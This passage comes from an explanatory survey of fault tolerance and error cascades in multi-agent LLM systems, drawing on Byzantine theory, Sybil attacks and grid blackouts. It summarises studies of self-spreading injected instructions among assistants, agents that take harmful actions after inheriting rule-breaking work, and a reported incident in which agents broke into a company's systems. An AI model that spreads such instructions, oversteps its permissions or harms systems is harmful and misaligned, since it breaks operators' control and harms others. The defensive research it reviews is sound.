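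New information can help even when no program can decide the whole question. *one axis no brake* studied debates among agents in which most started with the wrong answer. The debates turned the shared mistake into a confident consensus. Adding agents, using more varied models or including a stronger member didn't fix this, but giving the agents more information before they revised their answers helped. For the permission change, this could mean testing it in an isolated copy of the system and giving the reviewers a record of what the account could then reach.

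Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, warns that a large majority can reflect a single mistake if several agents inherit the same wrong source. Repeated answers from one model have the same weakness. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model and eight from a Claude Sonnet model. Three further attempts all supported the wrong answer in four of the DeepSeek cases and two of the Sonnet cases. A designer who checked only disagreements, to save time and money, would have missed these six errors. Checking a random sample of all proposals, including unanimous ones, can catch some of these errors and also provides fresh data for estimating e and u.

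## Can the number of faulty agents be bounded in advance?

Every bound so far assumes that f, the largest number of faulty nodes, is known. In a sensor network, a designer can often justify a particular value of f. The team at Reventador knew that it had installed sixteen nodes, and each additional node would have taken an attacker about as much work to break as the one before. This reasoning fails if an attacker can add fake nodes, if a faulty node can make honest ones faulty, or if a single flaw makes every node vulnerable at once.

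### One machine with many names

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) distinguishes between an entity, such as a physical computer, and an identity, the name it presents to others. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities. Designers usually choose f as a limit on the number of faulty entities, although voting rules count identities.

Suppose a network of 100 machines runs a protocol that works as long as fewer than a third of its nodes are faulty. It can tolerate 33 faulty machines if each has one identity. If each faulty machine can present ten identities, five machines are enough to break it, because they hold 50 of the 145 identities, which is more than a third.

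Douceur asks how a node could tell, without a trusted authority, that two strangers are different machines. The only direct test is to set tasks that a single machine couldn't do alone, such as solving many computational puzzles at the same time. Nodes can also let accepted identities vouch for new ones. Douceur proves that both methods have limits:

- A machine with ten times the resources of the weakest honest machine can pass as ten machines, because the test must be easy enough for the weakest to pass.
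- If the tests happen at different times, one machine can take them one after another and present any number of identities.
- If a node accepts every newcomer for whom q accepted identities vouch, then q faulty machines can vouch for any number of false identities.
- If honest nodes don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even a weak machine can show a different identity to each group of q honest nodes. With 100 honest nodes and q = 5, it gets 20 identities.

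Large networks can't realistically avoid all of these problems, so Douceur concludes that they need an authority to certify identities. The authority may be easy to overlook, as when a system names its nodes by their internet addresses and so relies on the organisations that allocate addresses. Later researchers found few alternatives. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* covers 90 papers, about half of which either propose certification or offer no solution.

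### False identities in sensor networks

A sensor network usually has an owner who can act as the authority. But its nodes are cheap and often unguarded, so an attacker may capture one and read its secret keys. *The Sybil Attack in Sensor Networks* (Newsome, Shi and colleagues, 2004) classifies Sybil attacks by whether the attacker invents identities or steals them from real nodes, whether it uses them all at once or one after another, and whether it lets them communicate directly or claims that they are reachable only through its own device. False identities can swing a vote or distort an average. They can also spread the blame for misbehaviour, so that no single identity misbehaves often enough for the network to exclude it.

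One defence uses the fact that a simple radio can transmit on only one channel at a time. A node assigns each neighbour a channel, has them all transmit at once, and listens on one channel at random. If that channel is silent, the neighbour assigned to it is false. With s false identities among n neighbours, the chance of missing all of them in r rounds is

((n − s)/n)ʳ

With one false identity among 15 neighbours, the chance that the test misses it is about 25% after 20 rounds and less than 2% after 60. The test needs enough channels, however. With only five channels, five malicious devices can hide five false identities forever, because the devices that aren't being tested can transmit for the false identities that are.

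Newsome and colleagues compare this test with four other defences.

| Defence | What it checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Radio test | Whether all neighbours can transmit at once | Identities used one after another, or reachable only through another node |
| Position check | Whether two identities are in the same place | Identities reachable only through another node |
| Registration | Whether the owner's list includes the identity | Stolen identities |
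| Preloaded keys | Whether the node holds the keys that belong to its identity | Stolen identities |
| Code attestation | Whether the node runs the right program | Nothing in principle, if a reliable method exists |

They consider preloaded keys the most promising defense. In their best scheme, each node stores 200 keys, and an attacker has to capture about 400 nodes to get even a 5% chance of being able to invent new identities. Code attestation also has a weakness, because an attacker might restore the correct program for the check and replace it afterwards.

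An attacker can also copy one captured node onto many devices. Newsome and colleagues treat this as a separate attack because each device has only one identity. They suggest recording the location of each identity, which would reveal an identity that appears in several places.

### What counts as one agent?

Copying an LLM agent takes no new hardware, and one data centre can run thousands of them. A computational puzzle would therefore measure how much computing power an operator can afford, which is a poor guide to the number of separate operators. Radio and position checks don't help either, because agents have no radio or fixed location of their own.

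Registration and keys carry over from sensor networks to AI agents. A company that launches its own agents can give each one a key and reject messages from anyone else. This prevents outsiders from adding votes, but sixteen valid keys may still belong to sixteen copies of one model with the same prompt. How to count agents depends on the fault. The agents of a dishonest operator count as one, as do the copies of a flawed model or the agents that rely on a stale data feed.

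Certification is harder across company boundaries. Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents in open environments without a central authority. Douceur found Sybil attacks practically unavoidable in the last case. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps in the infrastructure that other controls depend on. Such a standard would have to settle who issues identities and, if agents vote, how many identities one operator may have.

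### A worm for light bulbs

Even a perfect list of identities doesn't prevent a listed node from being compromised later. Some devices accept new software by radio, which can let an attack spread from one to the next. *IoT Goes Nuclear* (Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2017) showed that a worm could spread this way between Philips Hue smart lamps. An infected lamp could replace the software of every compatible lamp within range, and each of those could do the same.

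Whether such a worm spreads across a city depends on how densely people have installed the lamps. Let A be the city's area and D the distance over which one lamp can infect another. If we draw a circle with a radius of D/2 around each lamp, two lamps are within range when their circles overlap. Once the circles' combined area exceeds about 1.128 times the area of the city, most lamps suddenly belong to a single connected group. The critical number of lamps is therefore

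N = 1.128A/[π(D/2)²]

For Paris, with an area of 105 square kilometres and a range of 100 metres, this is about 15,000 lamps. With fewer lamps, an outbreak would stay in one neighbourhood, while with more, it could spread from one lamp to most of the city. The estimate depends heavily on the range, which Philips engineers told the researchers can be less than 30 metres in a dense city. At 30 metres, the formula gives about 168,000 lamps.

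The researchers used a car and a drone to take over real lamps, but they calculated the city-wide spread without releasing a worm. The worm depended on a specific bug, which Philips fixed after the researchers reported it. LLM agents are harder to protect because they have to process text from others to do their work, and no single fix can separate all harmful instructions from useful ones.

### Agents converted by text

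*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) used simulations to measure how far malicious instructions spread among personal assistants linked only by the files their users shared. Each assistant had a private memory and worked for one person. The researchers ran 36 scenarios with 3 to 12 assistants each, planting the instructions in one file, and three scenarios with 30 assistants, planting them in three files. The attacker's goals ranged from promoting a soft drink to running software of their choice.

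| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Chance of adopting it after reading an infected file | Share infected in groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 69% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 76% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 94% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 90–100% |

A Byzantine protocol for 30 nodes tolerates at most nine faulty ones. In these groups of 30, no more than three assistants started with an infected file, but at least 18 ended up infected in every run. Just over half of the infected assistants didn't infect any others, while the most active fifth caused 69% of all transmissions.

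These rates come from a determined attacker under favourable conditions. The researchers tuned the instructions to each model, which took 4,002 development runs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. The assistants' software saved memories without screening them and allowed connections to outside servers, both of which the main version of the attack needed. A simple classifier that checked memories before the software saved them caught every infected one, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

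*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied instructions that spread through conversation between pairs of agents. The software wiped each agent's context, the text its model is currently processing, between sessions, but the instructions survived in files. If an agent had stored them in the file that its software loads at the start of every session, it infected its next partner 55% of the time. If it had stored them in another file, the rate was 17%, mostly because the agent never passed them on.

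Susceptibility differed between models, but not simply by ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a task of their own spread the instructions less, often because the task distracted them. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions stopped nearly all infections, even when the researchers tried to develop messages to overcome it. The warned agent often persuaded the infected one to delete the self-spreading instructions. Using the same methods, the researchers also failed to develop messages that spread through a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message.

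Agents can be converted without any text written to spread from agent to agent. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents take over unfinished work in which a previous agent was already breaking the rules. On normal tasks, the agents took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of cases, depending on the model. After inheriting the unsafe work, they did so in 40% to 95% of cases, 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when someone asked for the same harm directly. Testing agents only from a clean context would therefore badly underestimate f. The experiment covered only one handover, so it doesn't show that the behaviour would continue through further handovers.

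Wu and colleagues were partly responding to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. They cite an investigation that found about 1,200 participants on an unauthorised message board and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. This doesn't prove that the agents converted each other, because they may have found the board independently or received similar inputs. But agents on separate tasks may have more ways to communicate than their designers realise. Wu and colleagues found that they could pass data between two supposedly separate environments in one widely used test setup.

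### Converted or only persuaded?

An agent can also give up a correct answer without adopting anyone's goal. In Hu and Qu's experiment, models called harmless texts unsafe after fictional colleagues had done so, but the models were still following their instructions. In He and Yu's terms, such peer pressure raises e or u, the limits on honest mistakes, while malicious instructions that take over an agent raise f.

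The difference matters for the size of a quorum. Suppose a group of 13 agents has f = 2 and e = 2. A quorum must be larger than (13 + 2)/2, so requiring eight votes prevents two conflicting changes from both being approved. If a message persuades three more honest agents to approve a bad change, e rises to 5, but the change still fails because it gets only seven votes. If the message instead makes those three agents faulty, f rises to 5. Two conflicting changes could then both get eight votes, because the five faulty agents can vote for both and the eight honest ones may split evenly.

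### One flaw in every device

If every device has the same weakness, an attacker can compromise many of them without contagion. In October 2016, the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one attacker's control, flooded the internet company Dyn with traffic and made many popular websites hard to reach. According to Ronen and colleagues, the attackers used default passwords and an outdated remote-login service to take over web cameras from a single manufacturer. A limit such as "at most a third are faulty" would have had no basis for these cameras, because a password that worked on one could work on all of them.

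All the smart lamps of one type accepted software updates protected by the same key, so anyone who extracted the key once could create updates for all of them. Copies of one language model have a similar weakness, since instructions that work on one copy will probably work on the others. Using several models helps only if they have different weaknesses. Papadopoulos and colleagues developed some of their messages on Claude Haiku 4.5, and these usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too.

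### Faults that move

Classical theory covers one kind of changing fault. In mobile Byzantine models, an intruder controls at most f nodes at a time but can move to different ones between rounds, so it may eventually have controlled every node. When the intruder leaves a node, that node goes back to running the correct program, but its data may still be corrupted.

Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*, work out how many nodes trimming algorithms need in this situation. They start from an earlier result for a mixture of faults:

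n > 3a + 2s + b

Here a is the number of nodes that can send different values to different recipients, s is the number that send the same wrong value to everyone, and b is the number whose fault is obvious, such as nodes that stay silent. The formula follows from trimming, in which a node has to discard a + s values at each end, or 2a + 2s in total. It also has to keep more than a values, because the lists of two honest nodes can differ in up to a places.

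The f nodes that the intruder currently controls can always equivocate, so a is at least f. The bound then depends on how the f nodes that the intruder has just left behave in the next round.

| What a node does after the intruder leaves | Nodes needed | Largest f with 16 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| It recovers before it can send anything wrong, because the intruder moves only with messages | n > 3f | 5 |
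| It knows that it was faulty and stays silent for a round | n > 4f | 3 |
| It doesn't know, and sends the same possibly wrong value to everyone | n > 5f | 3 |
| It doesn't know, and sends messages that the intruder prepared | n > 6f | 2 |

In the last case, f intruders can control the messages of 2f nodes in one round, because they control the messages of both the nodes they now occupy and those they have just left. *Reliable Broadcast despite Mobile Byzantine Faults* (2023) explains this for a related model.

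Two assumptions limit how well these results apply to a fleet of agents. The first is that each node has tamper-proof storage containing a copy of the correct program. The second is that an intruder must leave one node to enter another. Malicious instructions can stay in the first agent after they reach a second, so these models don't cover faults that spread this way.

### Resetting nodes on a schedule

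To keep the number of captured nodes low, the operator can regularly reset every node to a clean state, whether or not it seems faulty. This is called proactive recovery, and Castro and Liskov later added it to their protocol. The limit f then applies only to the period between resets, instead of the system's whole lifetime.

Suppose a network has sixteen nodes, each of which resets every twelve hours, and an attacker captures one node every four hours. The attacker then controls about three nodes at any time, and perhaps one more is silent during its reset. The formula for mixed faults requires more than 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 nodes, so sixteen are enough. If the attacker captures a node every hour, it can control up to twelve at once, and the network would need more than 37 nodes.

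Resets can't keep up with an attacker who captures every node within a minute. If a node still has the underlying flaw after a reset, the same attack can succeed again. If the attacker has copied a node's secret key, the operator also has to replace the key, or the attacker can keep using the node's identity.

### What would a reset have to clear?

Restarting a sensor's program clears most of its state. An LLM agent's state is spread across the context of the current session, summaries and plans the model has written, long-term memory, and files it shares with others.

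Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, tested how to remove a piece of information from a running agent, such as a secret or an instruction from a malicious web page. They used three small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- Deleting the entry from long-term memory changed nothing. The agents revealed the information as often as if nobody had deleted it.
- Telling the agent to forget it seemed to work on a single question, but the agents always revealed it when the researchers asked in six different ways.
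- Removing the original text left traces in summaries. In one test, agents still acted on a deleted preference in 80% of cases, without ever mentioning it.
- Going back to a saved state from before the information arrived, and replaying everything since then without it, worked as well as a full reset.

Replay works because it regenerates everything the model produced after the unwanted text arrived, all of which may depend on that text. If the text arrived at step τ of a session with T steps, the system has to repeat T − τ + 1 steps. For example, it repeats 11 steps if the text arrived at step 90 of 100. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can do better in the worst case without knowing which later steps the text influenced. The proof assumes that the agent has done nothing irreversible in the outside world, such as sending an email, since the text arrived.

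Restoring an agent to a state from before the unwanted text arrived requires knowing when it arrived. A scheduled reset is done without knowing this, so it has to return the agent to a state that is certainly clean, possibly its original one. A thermometer loses almost nothing in such a reset, but an agent may lose weeks of useful memory. Keeping a shortened memory isn't a safe compromise, because *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that neither cutting off old entries nor summarising them reliably removed malicious instructions.

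Saved states also need protection. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), backups beyond the agent's reach restored it correctly after all eight attacks tested, but attacks could also destroy backups within its reach. The mobile Byzantine models likewise assume tamper-proof storage. Each restoration in the tests also erased the one legitimate update that the researchers had made since the backup.

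Shared files are the hardest part because they don't belong to any one agent. In one simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. In another, the spread stopped for more than 20 steps and then resumed because infected files were still in circulation. An agent whose memory had just been cleared could pick up the same instructions again from the next file it opened, so the operator would have to clean or replace the shared files too.

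Researchers have paid little attention to recovery. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) counted 452 safeguards in the literature on attacks against AI agents, only two of which dealt with recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found no shared benchmark for recovery. The experiments by Yao and colleagues and in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* restored individual agents. Neither reset a whole fleet on a schedule while malicious instructions were spreading through it, so they don't show how often an operator would have to reset it.

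## How does one local failure spread through a whole network?

A cascade is a chain of failures in which each one helps cause the next. It can start with a single ordinary fault, without any attacker. In an overload cascade, a failed node's work moves to other nodes, which then have more than they can handle. In an adoption cascade, nodes copy a wrong value or a false claim from their neighbours. Designers need to know which mechanism they face, because spare capacity protects a network from overload but does not stop a false claim from spreading.

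### When work moves to the surviving nodes

In 2002 Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai published a simple model of overload cascades. Every pair of nodes exchanges something, such as data or energy, along the shortest route between them. A node's load L is the number of these routes that pass through it before any failure, and its capacity is

C = (1 + α)L

where α is the share of spare capacity. When a node fails, the routes change. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails too, which changes the routes again, and this continues until no remaining node has too much load.

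Suppose five nodes, A to E, form a ring. Neighbours exchange data directly, and the shortest route between any other pair passes through one node, so each node has a load of 1. If A fails, the ring becomes the chain B–C–D–E. C now carries the routes from B to D and from B to E, while D carries those from B to E and from C to E, so both loads double to 2. With 50% spare capacity (α = 0.5), C and D can each handle a load of only 1.5, so they fail too, and B and E lose all contact. The other four nodes survive the loss of A only if α is at least 1.

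Motter and Lai found in simulations that networks are especially fragile when a few nodes carry much of the load. Removing one of those nodes could break most of the network apart, while removing a random node usually did little.

When a power line shuts down, its current shifts to the remaining lines. On 14 August 2003, such a cascade left about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario without power. A US–Canadian task force traced the start to Ohio, where the alarm software of the utility FirstEnergy had stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. without the operators noticing. Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three major lines sagged into trees and shut down. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load, so an overgrown tree caused the failure, not an overload. But its current moved to other lines, and a line that carries more current heats up, expands and sags further.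 The second line was at 88% of its rating when it failed, and the third was at 93%.

Smaller lines then overloaded and failed one after another. At 4:06 p.m. another major line shut down because its heavy current and low voltage triggered a relay meant for short circuits. By 4:13 p.m. more than 500 generating units had stopped. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 p.m. could have prevented the wider blackout, which eventually cut off about 40 times as much demand.

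### Overloads that outlast their cause

In computing, an overload can continue after the original fault is gone, because failed requests create more work. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second and normally receives 280, and programs retry once if they get no answer in time. If a brief network fault makes every request time out, the retries double the traffic to 560 requests a second. The database still can't keep up after the network recovers, so requests keep timing out and programs keep retrying. New requests have to fall below 150 a second before the database can catch up, although it handled 280 before the fault.

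Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, use the term "metastable failure" for a failure that a feedback loop keeps going after its trigger has disappeared. The loop often comes from a feature that normally makes the system more reliable or efficient, such as retries.

According to Amazon's report on its October 2025 cloud outage, two programs that update internet address records interfered with each other and left the record for a database service in northern Virginia empty. Engineers repaired the record in less than three hours. But a separate system, which manages the physical machines that run customers' virtual servers, relied on the database to stay in contact with those machines. When the database returned, the system tried to restore contact with all of them at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and each timeout added another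 attempt to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. Customers could not launch new servers normally until about eleven hours after the database had recovered.

### When nodes copy their neighbours

In Duncan Watts's 2002 model of adoption cascades, each node switches from one state to another once the share of its neighbours that have switched reaches a threshold φ. If φ = 0.2, one neighbour is enough to switch a node with up to five neighbours, but a node with six needs two. Large cascades are impossible in very sparse networks, because these consist of separate pieces, and in very dense ones, because a single neighbour has little influence. Near the highest density that allows large cascades, they are rare, but those that do happen cover almost the whole network. Such a network may absorb many small shocks before an apparently similar one spreads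 almost everywhere.

Other models treat adoption more like an infection, in which each contact carries its own risk. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, applied one to a false claim that spreads among LLM agents. In each round, an agent that holds the claim passes it to each agent that reads its messages with probability β, and an agent drops the claim with probability δ. While few agents hold the claim, its spread is approximately

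s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]s(t)

Here s(t) lists each agent's probability of holding the claim, I is the identity matrix, and A has a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages. Let ρ(A) be the largest eigenvalue of A, which measures how strongly the links reinforce each other. The claim starts to multiply if

βρ(A) > δ

For five agents that all read each other, ρ(A) is 4. For a hub that exchanges messages with four workers, it is 2. If β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, a false claim would therefore spread in the fully linked network but die out in the hub network.

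This threshold can mislead when a workflow lasts only a few steps. In a one-way chain, where each agent reads only the one before it, a claim can travel from the first agent to the last even though ρ(A) is zero and the formula predicts that nothing will multiply. When Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword at the start of a five-agent chain, it reached 92% of the agents.

They estimated β at 0.92 in the chain but only 0.37 in the fully linked group, so each sender had less influence when an agent read several others. The codeword still reached 98% of the fully linked agents, because each had more chances to pick it up.

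### Which mechanism fits LLM agents?

LLM agents can suffer from both. A fleet's agents may call the same model servers and tools, and an agent that gets an error often tries again, so retry storms are possible. Messages between agents also add load. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that teams whose agents exchanged messages used between 263% and 515% more tokens than a single agent. Human reviewers can also become the bottleneck. Reid and colleagues' list of system-level failures in agent fleets includes oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

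Experiments on agents have mostly studied adoption, because one agent's output usually becomes part of another agent's input. An infection model fits when a single message can mislead the receiver. Watts's model better fits the agents in De Marzo and colleagues' game, because they tended to follow the majority.

The two mechanisms can also combine. If an overloaded reviewer starts approving work without checking it, false claims will pass more easily to the next agent.

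### Errors at the centre and at the edge

Xie and colleagues tested how far an error spreads in teams of three or four agents built with six popular software frameworks. They added a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source to one agent's standing instructions. In five frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run, and in the sixth, an average of 89% had. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

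In two of the frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, a manager agent distributes work and collects the results. When the researchers planted the notice with the manager, the infection rate was 100% in both. When they planted it with a worker, the rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A worker's error reaches the other workers only if the manager accepts it, whereas the manager passes its own errors to every worker as part of their tasks.

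These tests show what happens once an agent has accepted a false claim, but not how often agents accept one, because agents are supposed to follow standing instructions. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it almost never reached the final result, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did in 46.7% of runs. But when the message presented the same kind of claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs outside CrewAI.

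### Which team structures lose the least?

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared three multi-agent structures, each with one faulty agent, in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They ran six existing systems on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and had them write code, solve maths problems, translate, and judge texts. They made an agent faulty by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages.

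| Structure | How agents communicate | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent oversees others that discuss the task | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents exchange messages in both directions | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Hierarchical teams probably did better because several agents worked on the same subtask, so the agent at the top received more than one version of the answer. In a linear team, no other agent may have done the faulty agent's part. Redundant work may therefore explain more of the difference than hierarchy does.

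The comparison is also rough because only two systems represented each structure, and the systems differed in their roles and number of agents. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for the hierarchical systems, 9.2% and 12.1% depending on how the errors were introduced.

Even in a good structure, some agents do more damage than others when they fail. Huang and colleagues tested two non-hierarchical systems, comparing a faulty agent that assigns tasks with one that carries them out. Code scores fell further when the faulty agent assigned the tasks. In one system they fell to 25.3, compared with 29.3 when the faulty agent carried out tasks, and in the other to 22.0, compared with 26.8. This agrees with the results for managers and workers in *From Spark to Fire*.

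Kim, Gu and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same total computing budget and found that the best structure depends on the task. Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could study different sources at the same time. They did 50.3% worse in a Minecraft planning game, where each step depends on the one before.

### Do teams multiply errors seventeenfold?

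Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that agents working separately amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra computing work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens the agents use. They don't measure how much more often teams fail.

The actual failure rates differ by much less than a factor of 17. Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and separately working agents on 37.0%, so their failure rates were 53.4% and 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. A 17-fold difference would be impossible, because even a team that failed every task would fail less than twice as often as a single agent.

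The larger figure also can't measure errors spreading between agents, because the agents that worked separately exchanged no messages and a program only joined their answers together. After the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, their measure of amplification did not significantly predict performance.

### Predicting the effect of an error

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict how strongly a team of agents reacts to an error from measurements of each agent. They ran each task twice, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model scored how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. They used these scores to estimate how strongly each agent passes on a change, then combined the estimates along the links between agents.

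In a simple chain, the fractions that each agent passes on multiply. If three agents pass on 80%, 50% and 90% of a change, the final output changes by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36% of the original amount. The full model tracks four kinds of error, including factual mistakes and irrelevant content, and includes cases where one kind causes another.

Yu and colleagues tested six team structures with three Qwen models. The predicted order, from the weakest reaction to the strongest, had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured order, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that ignored the links between agents. But the predicted sizes of the reactions were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. The predictive model can therefore help a designer compare teams, but not estimate how likely a team is to fail.

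In the same experiments, an error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while an error in the input that all the agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27. Much of the danger in these teams thus came from a common cause rather than from agents misleading each other. One wrong input is also a milder fault than an agent that keeps making mistakes, which may be why the losses were smaller than in most of Huang and colleagues' teams.

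### Links carry both errors and corrections

An agent with more neighbours can compare more answers, but it also has more sources of false claims. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) expresses this trade-off as two limits on the number of links.

Voting sets the lower limit on the number of neighbours. An agent with k neighbours takes the majority of k + 1 answers, its own and theirs. If each answer is right 65% of the time and mistakes are independent, the agent needs at least 16 neighbours for the majority to be right 90% of the time.

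The upper limit comes from contagion. Let τ be the average number of times that an agent holding a false claim exposes each neighbour to it, and let q be the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim. Each agent that holds the claim then passes it to about qτk others, so the claim multiplies if qτk is greater than 1. Niu and colleagues work out an example with 32 agents and τ = 0.12:

- If q = 1/6, the claim dies out even when all the agents are linked, so any number of neighbours from 16 to 31 meets both limits.
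- If q = 1/3, each agent can have between 16 and 24 neighbours.
- If q = 2/3, the claim multiplies once agents have 13 or more neighbours, so no network meets both limits.

The upper limit assumes that every new link adds the same exposure. If each sender instead divides a fixed total influence among its receivers, more links make each link weaker, and the threshold doesn't depend on the number of links. The lower value of β in Xie and colleagues' fully linked group suggests that real agents may fall between these two cases.

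The lower limit is too optimistic because it assumes that agents make mistakes independently. At the correlation that Li and Hai estimated for open models from different families, agents that are each right 65% of the time can't get much above 69% by voting, far short of the 90% target, however many neighbours they have. Every added link could still carry errors.

Niu and colleagues also ran a test with six agents running grok-4.3. An agent received a false report with a stated reliability of 80% and had its own correct source, also with a stated reliability. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the source with the higher stated reliability, and it answered "unsure" when the two were equal. A third of the exposed neighbours therefore adopted the false claim in every network. The average number of neighbours misled by the first agent rose from 0.67 with two links to 1.67 with five because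 more neighbours received the report. The test confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how readily agents believe false claims without reliability scores.

### Agents can repair what they receive

An agent can notice and correct a mistake in a message, whereas a power line can't reduce the extra current that reaches it. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) followed individual claims through chains of two or three models that rewrote each other's answers on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. The table shows what happened to unsupported claims as they passed from one agent to the next.

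| Outcome | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Kept | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Amplified | 7.3% |
| Other changes, including overcorrection | 5.4% |

In chains of three agents, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.42 to 0.27. But factual accuracy also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9%, because the agents sometimes removed or distorted correct details.

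Part of the improvement came from the order of the models. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 70B last. When the researchers put GPT-5.3 last, the final score was about 0.33, which is still better than the 0.42 GPT-5.3 scored when it went first. Later agents therefore do seem to have repaired some errors.

Huang and colleagues found that planting an error can improve the final result. In one case, they added an obvious bug to a program that already contained another. A second agent noticed the new bug and asked for a correction, and the rewritten program had neither bug. Bigger mistakes can also do less harm because other agents notice them. In three systems, putting errors in 60% of the lines did less damage than putting them in 40%. Subtle errors were harder to repair, and a comment that the bug had already been fixed was enough to make agents accept faulty code.

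More capable models should be better at finding mistakes, but their own mistakes may also be more convincing. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models reached almost complete consensus and corrected very few errors, while small ones stayed more independent. This conflicts with the repairs that Jamshidi and colleagues observed. One possible reason is that their agents had to improve an answer, whereas agents that only continue a task have less reason to question what they receive.

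### Spare capacity, rate limits and circuit breakers

The simplest of several standard defences against overload is spare capacity. If k nodes share work equally and one fails, each survivor's load is multiplied by k/(k − 1), so each node needs spare capacity α of at least 1/(k − 1). Two nodes need 100% spare capacity, while ten need about 11%. The same calculation applies to agents that can take over each other's tasks, but nobody appears to have tested how much spare capacity a real fleet needs.

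Rate limits restrict how many requests a node may send or accept. In the database example, limiting retries to 5% of normal traffic would keep the total to 294 requests a second, just below the database's capacity of 300. Programs can also wait longer after each failed attempt and add a random delay, so that they don't all retry at the same moment.

A comparable rule for adoption cascades would limit each agent's total influence. Niu and colleagues tested this with 32 simulated nodes, not language models, that each had a two-thirds chance of adopting a false claim after exposure. With 30 neighbours per node and no limit, the claim reached at least seven nodes in 58% of runs. With a fixed limit per sender, it did so in at most 28% of runs, whatever the number of neighbours.

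A circuit breaker is a program that stops all requests to a failing service for a while so that the service can clear its queue, then sends a few to test whether it has recovered. Xie and colleagues included a similar rule in their defence for agents but did not test it separately. If a sender repeatedly fails to correct a claim that the system has identified as false, the system removes the claim and lets the rest of the message through.

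### Compartments and checks at handoffs

Dividing a network into compartments limits how far a failure can spread. In the 2003 blackout, Quebec largely kept its power because its grid connects to its neighbours through direct-current links, which don't pass on disturbances as ordinary lines do. The closest evidence for agents is that, in CrewAI and LangGraph, errors planted with a worker agent rarely got past the manager. But a manager that connects several compartments can spread its own mistakes to all of them.

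Researchers have tested checks at handoffs more thoroughly. Huang and colleagues tried an instruction that told every agent to challenge the messages it received, and an added inspector that read and corrected every message. In a linear team that writes code, a faulty agent had lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3. The instruction alone raised it to 70.7, the inspector alone to 74.4, and both together to 75.0, recovering 96% of the loss. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, and only one was faulty.

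Xie and colleagues built a program that splits each message into claims and checks them against claims it has already confirmed. It lets supported claims through and returns contradicted ones to the sender with the evidence against them. Depending on its settings, it either labels the remaining claims as uncertain or looks for evidence. The table compares two of its settings with other defences, with results averaged over three frameworks and three ways of presenting a false claim.

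| Defence | Results without the false claim | Usable results without the false claim | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| A guardrail checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| A program checks which agents may pass work to which | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |
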